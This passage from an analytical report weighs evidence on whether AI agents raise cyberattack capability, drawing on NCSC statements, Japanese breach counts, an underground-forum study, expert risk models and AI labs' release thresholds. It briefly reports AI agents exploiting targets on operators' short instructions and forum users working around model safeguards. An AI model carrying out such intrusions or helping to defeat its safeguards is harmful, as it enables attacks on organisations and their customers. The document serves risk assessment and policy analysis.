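The NCSC's statements about capability seem to conflict. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's post as saying that the tools these agents use "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to", which seems to mean that a typical attacker could already get the same tools. But the post also says that the frameworks contribute to "an uplift in capability".

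The first statement is probably about the individual tools that an agent runs, such as programs that look for known weaknesses, and the second about the whole framework, in which a model picks the tools, runs them and reacts to the results. Such a framework exploits only old weaknesses, but by the NCSC's account it works faster than a person, searches exhaustively, learns from its failures at once and costs little to run at scale.

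Nearly everything on that list is what Rodriguez and colleagues call throughput uplift. The NCSC itself says the change is in how quickly and persistently attackers can work, and at what cost. Its statement about capability also concerns the *typical* attacker, who presumably knows how to use the common tools. The same framework could still provide capability uplift to a novice who couldn't combine those tools unaided. The NCSC's wording doesn't establish whether this is happening.

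Knowing who uses the frameworks would help to settle the question, and the available accounts point to a mixture. Martin reports an FBI warning that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex. CyberScoop reports that CrowdStrike, a US security company, is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly delegate decisions to AI agents. In one of CrowdStrike's cases, an attacker named a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked for a way in, and the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. A CrowdStrike analyst stressed how rudimentary the instructions were. As in the Cairn case, however, short instructions are weak evidence of low skill. Established groups that hand over work to agents can cause a large rise in attacks even if no newcomers take part.

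The rise seems to have been sudden. On 22 September, Martin wrote that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable increase in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC dated the increase to September. Neither Martin nor CyberScoop gives a number of incidents, though, so "marked" could mean a 50% rise or a tenfold one.

The increase may be more visible because these frameworks generate a lot of traffic, which makes their attacks easier to notice and to recognise as automated. A human intruder who quietly exploited the same weakness might never have been counted. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier, in which case the number of recorded AI-assisted attacks could fall while the real number grew.

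### Japan's October

Businesses in Japan report breaches to the Personal Information Protection Commission, and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the commission's published counts for unauthorised access. The periods differ in length, so the daily rate is the fairest comparison.

| Period | Reported incidents | Per day |
|---|---:|---:|
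| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

By September, the rate had tripled from the previous fiscal year. In October it rose fivefold, to about 15 times the previous year's rate. The figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total is higher.

This surge doesn't seem to continue a long rise in reporting. Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* (2026) reports 19,417 breaches of all kinds in the year to March 2026, down from 21,007 the year before. MLex's *Japan's privacy commission issues more supervisory guidance in 1Q* (2026) reports that the first three months of 2026 were 12% below the earlier quarterly average.

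But one attack can produce many reports. When an intruder breaks into a supplier that holds data for many companies, each of them may have to report it. The Personal Information Protection Commission received 2,745 reports about a break-in at MK System, which runs personnel software, more than three times the October figure. The Japan Times (2025) attributed a 57% jump in reported breaches in fiscal 2024 to that incident. Something similar could explain part of October's surge. A single shared cause is less likely, because the organisations that disclosed possible leaks at the end of the month included a life insurer, a university hospital, a restaurant chain and an airline, though some of them may rely on the same software.

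The regulator also dates incidents by when companies report them, which may be weeks after the break-in. In early October, news of large leaks may have prompted other companies to check their systems and find intruders who had been there since summer.

AI's role is the least certain element. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, while Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt struggling to address cyberattacks on companies* (2026) says only that people believe attackers have begun to use AI. The counts measure unauthorised access regardless of the tools used.

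Another explanation involves AI but no attack planning. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* argues that Japanese companies used to be difficult targets for foreign hackers, who couldn't read the language, and that AI has removed this protection. If so, some of the new attackers may be experienced criminals who can now attack Japan too. That would be uplift, since they couldn't do this before, but it would be weak evidence about novices.

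### What forum members say

In contrast to what these surges suggest, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) found that AI had not done much to lower the skill barrier for newcomers to cybercrime. The researchers, from the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, used CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels.

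The researchers searched for words connected with AI and kept 97,895 discussion threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 10 December 2025. Software sorted these into topics. They then drew 300 threads at random, another 300 spread across the topics, and 2,603 that a language model had labelled as relevant to AI-assisted coding. Two researchers analysed this sample of 3,203 threads, and one read more than 20,000 further discussions.

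The random samples were important because the threads picked out by the language model would have given a misleading picture on their own. The researchers had also used the model to look for threads in which people said AI had helped them overcome a barrier, but its labels for such categories were almost always wrong, so they didn't use them as counts. The threads it chose were longer and more obviously about coding, while most of the successful uses of AI involved spam websites, social media bots and romance scams.

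Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used special "Dark AI" chatbots to learn hacking or build working tools. Most talk about these products consisted of speculation and requests for free access. Ordinary coding assistants did save time, but mainly for people who could already program. Forum members repeatedly told one another that a user has to know what to ask for and how to spot mistakes. The safeguards on mainstream models also got in the way, and by late 2024 members were complaining that workarounds rarely lasted more than a week.

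The effect on novices is small mainly because they already had scripts that other people had written and tested, which is also why script kiddies are a demanding baseline. An AI-written script that may not work is a poor substitute for one that does. Hughes and colleagues also argue that technical skill matters only marginally in today's cybercrime economy, where people can rent most of what they need and running the business takes more effort than the hacking. If they are right, software that supplies technical skill removes an obstacle that held back relatively few criminals.

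That argument is strongest for crimes that specialists have already packaged for sale, such as rented attacks that knock a website offline, because the buyer needs no plan. An attacker who wants to break into a particular company and find its customer records still has to plan, and no ready-made script covers every step.

### Does the forum study predate the agents?

The main sample ends in December 2025, before RAND's retest and all the intrusions by low-skilled operators in 2026. Hughes and colleagues later extended the data to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and analysed 575 of them closely. They found that forum members began using Claude for coding on a large scale in January. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results, and others announced finished projects but then failed to make money from them. Discussions of AI agents were mostly about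 dull administrative work and bots.

The extension therefore covers the first half-year of widespread coding agents, and it found no transformation. It stops about two months before the rise the NCSC describes, and before anyone publicly reported the campaigns with Cairn or BabidiGhost's agent, so it can't show whether forum members have changed their minds since.

The data also cover only open forums, not invitation-only groups or private messages, and Hughes and colleagues note that communities may be moving to services such as Discord and Telegram. People who have found a profitable method have a reason to keep it secret. The researchers answer that a real breakthrough would normally produce a secondary market in tools, guides and help, and they found almost none for AI agents.

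This argument is good for most criminal tools but weaker for attack planners. Nobody needs to buy a framework on a forum if its developers give it away for authorised testing. In a similar example from the study, members who asked for bots that could browse websites were told to use the AI companies' own agents. The man in Addis Ababa, who was active during the months the extended sample covers, used stolen copies of agents and did not need a secondary market.

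The forum study and Anthropic's figures therefore conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic looked only at people it had caught misusing its model, so all of them had tried AI for hacking. Hughes and colleagues looked at a community where many people talk about AI and few report much success with hacking. If 560 people ask Claude for malware they could have downloaded, Anthropic's figures rise without any change in the forum economy.

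### Why a count can't be read as uplift

The number of break-ins in an official record is the product of several quantities:

recorded break-ins = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × chance that someone detects and reports the break-in

An increase in any of them raises the total. In the table below, every explanation produces the same fivefold rise. The numbers are invented.

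| Invented explanation | Attackers | Attempts each | Success | Detected and reported | Recorded break-ins |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| Newcomers join | 500 | 10 | 10% | 50% | 250 |
| Same attackers work faster | 100 | 50 | 10% | 50% | 250 |
| Same attackers succeed more often | 100 | 10 | 50% | 50% | 250 |
| More attempts and better reporting | 100 | 25 | 10% | 100% | 250 |

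Only the newcomers would be a clear sign that the barrier to entry had fallen, and even they might be experienced criminals from another type of fraud. The NCSC's description fits the faster attackers best. If attackers work through more targets of the same kind, their chance of success against each one may stay the same.

Official records seldom include failed attempts. Without the number of attempts and the number of people who made them, nobody can calculate a success rate or the share of novices who succeed. Investigators are also finding it harder to count attackers. CyberScoop reports that hackers increasingly build new software for each attack, so analysts can no longer rely on a familiar set of tools to link several attacks to one group. They could therefore mistake one busy group for several new ones.

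Some attacks would also have happened without AI. An attacker who switches from an old scanner to an AI agent raises the number of AI-assisted attacks but not the total, so the NCSC's "marked rise" could include many people who only changed tools. Japan's figures avoid this problem because they count every reported case of unauthorised access, but they don't separate the cases that involved AI. The two increases happened at about the same time, which makes a common cause more likely, and cheap attack frameworks are a plausible one. However, the increases happened in different countries, and the records measure different things.

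Following the same organisations over time would give better evidence. If a few thousand of them logged attempted and successful intrusions in the same way every month, researchers could separate a rise in attempts from a rise in the success rate. Investigators would still have to trace attackers' histories to tell newcomers from existing attackers who had become faster.

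## Expert estimates, risk models and the thresholds built on them

A company has to decide whether to release an AI model before anyone can count the incidents involving it. The company has test scores, but they don't measure harm. An AI that solves half of a set of hacking challenges might help thousands of criminals or hardly any. To estimate the harm, analysts ask experts how well attackers would do with an AI that could pass the tests, and combine the answers in a risk model.

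### Nine models of attack

Murray and colleagues published nine such models in December 2025. Each covers one combination of attacker, target and method, and expresses the risk as expected economic damage per year:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The nine attacks range from phishing by amateurs (OC1) to espionage by the most capable states (OC5). The researchers chose common, realistic attacks that they expected AI to help with, so the results can't show how often AI helps attackers in general.

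The researchers estimated each attack's chance of success by dividing it into ATT&CK tactics, assuming that the attacker must succeed at every one, and multiplying the chances of success at each. They left out any tactic the attack didn't need, so the phishing model, for example, has no lateral movement.

Each tactic appears once in the models and either succeeds or fails, even if a real attacker would use it several times. The models also have no alternative routes, which is a serious omission when modelling attack planners, because planners are useful largely for finding another route when one fails. The models can represent a planner only indirectly, for instance by raising the chance of success at each tactic. Murray and colleagues list help with strategy and planning as a subject for future work.

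### From a test score to a number of attackers

The researchers described an AI's ability by the hardest task it could solve on one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. When the researchers ran their final calculations in October 2025, the best AI systems solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The risk models estimate the damage at that level of ability and at "saturation", where an AI can solve every task.

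No data link these scores to damage, so nine cybersecurity experts estimated the link through a modified Delphi process. In the usual version, experts make anonymous estimates, see how the group answered and revise their own. Here, the experts made estimates separately, discussed them in an online workshop and estimated again. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range.

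Each of the nine experts had to supply 50 sets of estimates, covering ten factors with five benchmark tasks each. This took so much work that they covered only one risk model, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates by simulating five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

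A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates. Each run picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values to get one possible level of damage. Many runs produced a distribution of possible damage. Because each run drew all its values from the same expert, an expert who was pessimistic about several factors produced some very high damage estimates.

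### How small gains compound

Because the model multiplies its factors, modest gains can add up to a large one. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented factor | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1.30 times |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 4 | 5 | 1.25 times |
| Chance of success | 5.0% | 6.6% | 1.32 times |
| Damage per success | $20,000 | $24,000 | 1.20 times |
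| Expected damage per year | $4.0 million | $10.3 million | 2.57 times |

The expected damage grew more than two and a half times, although no factor grew by more than a third. The gain in the chance of success could come from small improvements at each step. An attack with five steps succeeds about 5.0% of the time if each step works 55% of the time, and about 6.6% of the time if each step works 58% of the time.

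Murray and colleagues also calculated each factor's share of the total increase. In a multiplicative model, that share is the logarithm of the factor's gain divided by the sum of the logarithms of all the gains. In the example, the chance of success accounts for 29% of the increase, the number of attackers for 28%, attempts for 24% and damage for 19%. An experiment that measured only the chance of success would miss most of the increase.

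Errors compound in the same way. If an expert overestimates each of the four factors by 20%, the estimated damage is about twice what it should be.

### What the models estimated

| Attack | Attacker's level | Estimated effect of late-2025 AI on expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and email fraud | OC1 | Rise, the largest of the nine |
| Data theft with bought passwords | OC2 | Rise |
| Stealing access to sell to others | OC2 | Rise |
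| Denial of service (flooding a site with traffic) | OC3 | Rise |
| Ransomware, small company | OC3 | Rise |
| Ransomware, large company | OC3 | Fall |
| Sabotage, small infrastructure site | OC4 | Rise |
| Sabotage, large infrastructure site | OC4 | Rise |
| Espionage | OC5 | Fall |

Amateurs come first in the table, but the estimated gain doesn't shrink steadily as skill increases. Murray and colleagues found no consistent tendency for AI to help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse. Phishing and data theft had the largest increases in the number of attacks. But the estimated chance of success for data theft did not improve at the late-2025 level, so the extra damage from data theft came from other factors.

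Phishing showed the largest estimated gain for less-skilled attackers, but this result is weak evidence about attack planners. The simulated experts expected AI to help mainly by writing personalized emails and researching the recipients, neither of which involves finding a way through a network. The estimate is also one of those least directly supported by the tests behind it, because the researchers had no suitable benchmark for deceiving people and used hacking benchmarks instead.

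The models also leave out the largest possible gain for novices. Murray and colleagues excluded amateur attacks on critical infrastructure as unrealistic. They acknowledge the difficulty this creates, using the example of script kiddies attacking a uranium plant. If no such attacks happen without AI, applying any multiplier still gives zero, so experts would have to guess the new number without a baseline.

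The two falls in the table may be partly due to the method. The simulated experts thought that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is a plausible reason for a fall. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, and that can lower an average even when the best guess rises. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers used a distribution whose average is

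average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline is most likely 100 attackers, but could be anywhere from 50 to 600. The average is 175. If a simulated expert estimates 110 attackers with AI, within a range of 90 to 130, the average is 110. The average has fallen by 37% even though the most likely number has risen by 10%.

The ransomware model for small companies has estimates from both human and simulated experts. Their estimates of probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, these differences made the human experts' estimates of the total increase more than ten times as large in some cases. The other eight models, including both models for OC2 attackers and the one for amateurs, may therefore understate the risk.

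The human experts were also very unsure. Their average estimate of the total damage was higher than the middle half of the possible values, because a few extreme possibilities pulled it up. They were less sure about more capable AI. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and recommend using the results mainly for comparisons, such as ranking which risks to deal with first.

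### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

A developer can also ask which stages of an attack would take much less time, money or expertise with AI. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this approach in 2025, arguing that the main danger was a sharp drop in these requirements for stages that had always been demanding. They proposed tracking the time, money and expertise needed for a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods.

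To choose which types of attack to include, the researchers studied more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of major incidents. They settled on seven: phishing, malware, denial of service, intercepting communications, exploiting previously unknown flaws, and two common kinds of attack on websites. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that give attackers the most trouble. For this they used detailed timelines of real breaches from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, and asked experts to estimate the relative resources each stage had required in past cases.

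Averaging an AI's scores across all stages of an attack can hide how much it helps with a bottleneck. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, 80 of them spent finding a usable flaw and five on each of four other stages. One AI halves the time for the four short stages, and another halves only the time for the long one. The first saves ten hours and the second saves 40, although the second helps with only one stage and would have the lower average score.

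For a novice, a bottleneck may prevent the attack altogether. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of completing each of four stages but only a 1% chance of completing the fifth, so the whole attack succeeds 0.06% of the time. An AI that made the first four stages certain would raise this to 1%, while one that raised only the fifth stage to 50% would raise it to 3.1%.

Novices and experts have different bottlenecks. An expert may know how to find a flaw but need months to do it, while a novice may not know what to do next. Part of DeepMind's evidence came from how known "advanced persistent threats", organised groups often backed by states, used Google's own AI. A basket of these groups' attacks could miss the stages that stop beginners.

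The framework includes a measure that could help with this problem. Besides time and success rate, Rodriguez and colleagues propose recording how much expertise a person still needs when using AI, for example by looking at how complex the prompts have to be. RAND later tested something similar by giving agents simple prompts. DeepMind's published results, however, are about what the AI could do on its own.

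Those results come from 50 unpublished challenges made by Pattern Labs, an outside company. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, solved 11: six of the ten easiest, four of the 28 of medium difficulty and one of the 12 hard ones. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the AI of the time mainly increased attackers' speed and scale. They also found that developers' tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected other stages where AI showed promise, such as reconnaissance and avoiding detection.

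### The NCSC's forecast

Governments publish forecasts without this kind of arithmetic. In its 2026 annual review, published on 3 November, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Constantin (2026, *NCSC annual review*) reports that the agency also considered it "almost certain" that AI would act as a force multiplier.

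These phrases have fixed meanings in British intelligence assessments. "Likely" means a probability of roughly 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" 95% or more. These probabilities do not indicate how much damage to expect. A single AI-assisted ransomware attack on a hospital could make the forecast come true. The attackers could also be experienced criminals, so the forecast is not an estimate of uplift for novices.

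Earlier NCSC forecasts were more specific about who would benefit. In January 2024 the NCSC wrote that both skilled and less-skilled attackers were already using AI, but that more sophisticated uses were "highly likely" to remain restricted to those with resources such as good training data. In its 2025 forecast to 2027, it judged it "highly likely" that the spread of AI tools would give a wider range of attackers access to AI-enabled intrusion. The cases of the man in Addis Ababa and BabidiGhost are consistent with the later forecast, since both got their capabilities from tools that other people had built.

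In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC puts more emphasis on speed and scale, and expects attackers to pursue much the same goals faster and more efficiently. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit on a much larger scale. Horne said the danger was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us".

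Martin also reported that experts had still not observed a matching rise in exploitation, three weeks before the NCSC announced its "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. The two statements don't quite conflict, because attackers can use AI without exploiting newly found flaws. But the review covered events only up to the end of August, so even a new official forecast may use evidence that predates an important change.

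Outsiders can't easily check the NCSC's reasoning. According to the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, its analysts combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. The classified intelligence may make the forecasts more accurate than a public model could be, but critics who disagree with a forecast can't trace the disagreement to a particular estimate, as they can with Murray and colleagues' factors.

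### How the claim enters release decisions

AI companies have mostly used what Murray and colleagues call "if-then" rules, which require a company to apply certain safeguards if tests show that its model has a certain dangerous capability. For example, Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for AI that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe cyberattacks.

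Google DeepMind changed this wording twice in 2025. In February, it set the threshold at a tenfold or greater reduction in the cost or resources needed for a high-impact attack. In September, it changed the threshold to providing enough help with such attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The wording no longer mentioned amateurs, so an AI that helped only experts could now cross the threshold.

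Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reached the "High" level for cyber capability if it removed existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. The cyber threshold did not mention novices, although the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons in the same document was explicitly about helping them.

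Anthropic made a similar distinction in its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy. Its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covered significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. The company had no formal threshold for cyberattacks but committed to keep investigating the risk.

The companies also accepted different kinds of evidence. OpenAI combined automated tests with closer studies, such as having experts try to misuse the model. Google DeepMind used tests as early warnings. A high score led to further assessment but did not by itself prove that the model had crossed a threshold. None of the three companies required a trial with novices, like RAND's, before judging cyber risk.

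OpenAI applied its threshold in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity. It chose that classification as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack from beginning to end. It also added safeguards and a scheme to give vetted security professionals fuller access. OpenAI could make this decision without knowing how much a novice would gain from the model.

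There is a good argument for leaving novices out of the threshold, since victims suffer the same damage whoever attacks them, but the change makes risk models more important. A company can test directly whether an amateur completes an attack, at least in an exercise. To decide whether an AI model adds "expected harm at severe scale", it also needs to estimate how many attackers there are, how often they try and how much damage they do, which no test of the AI alone can show.

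### Objections and the modellers' replies

Once an AI system solves all of a benchmark, the risk models produce the same estimate for it and every better system. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and less than a year and a half later Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. The replacement tests may not stay useful for long either. Two OpenAI models have now solved Zero Energy, which KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* describes as the hardest hacking test AISI had built.

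Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks on which scores could still improve, and their method lets users replace them. Replacing one takes considerable work because experts have to re-estimate every factor it affects. The researchers hope simulated experts will make this practical, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities are too low, and updates will repeat that error unless it is fixed.

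Critics can also object that experts influence one another, so their agreement may not be independent evidence. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by collecting initial estimates before the discussion, but the final estimates come after it. They are more worried about the experts who reviewed the baselines, because these experts saw a finished model and may have stayed close to its numbers. They suggest having several experts build models separately before comparing them, which would cost more.

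The nine experts' estimates for quantities varied widely, and they varied more for harder benchmark tasks. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group's average and their stated uncertainty averaged only 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were far from everyone else and still confident. One apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure three times lower. With only nine people, a single misunderstanding like this can noticeably change the result.

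The risk models also include little about defenders, who may respond to new attacks with AI of their own. Murray and colleagues reply that attackers will probably adopt AI sooner. They also assume that attackers can get past an AI model's safeguards, because determined people usually have. Both assumptions raise the estimates. For example, a risk model that assumes every attacker can get full use of an AI would overstate the AI's effect if only half of them could.

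The most fundamental objection is that nobody has checked the estimates against what happened. Murray and colleagues agree that controlled trials would be better where possible. But trials are expensive, can't realistically include the most capable state attackers, and measure only AI that already exists. The researchers compare their work to early risk assessment in aviation and nuclear power, which took decades to become reliable. They publish their numbers so that others can find which estimates are wrong.

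The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest source of change in any of the nine models. The simulated experts thought that limited infrastructure and the risk of arrest would keep that number down. Then, in 2026, BabidiGhost and one Cairn user each had agents attack more than a thousand targets within a month. These were only two campaigns, and neither closely matches any of the nine modeled attacks, but they suggest that future models should allow for a much larger rise in attempts by a single person.
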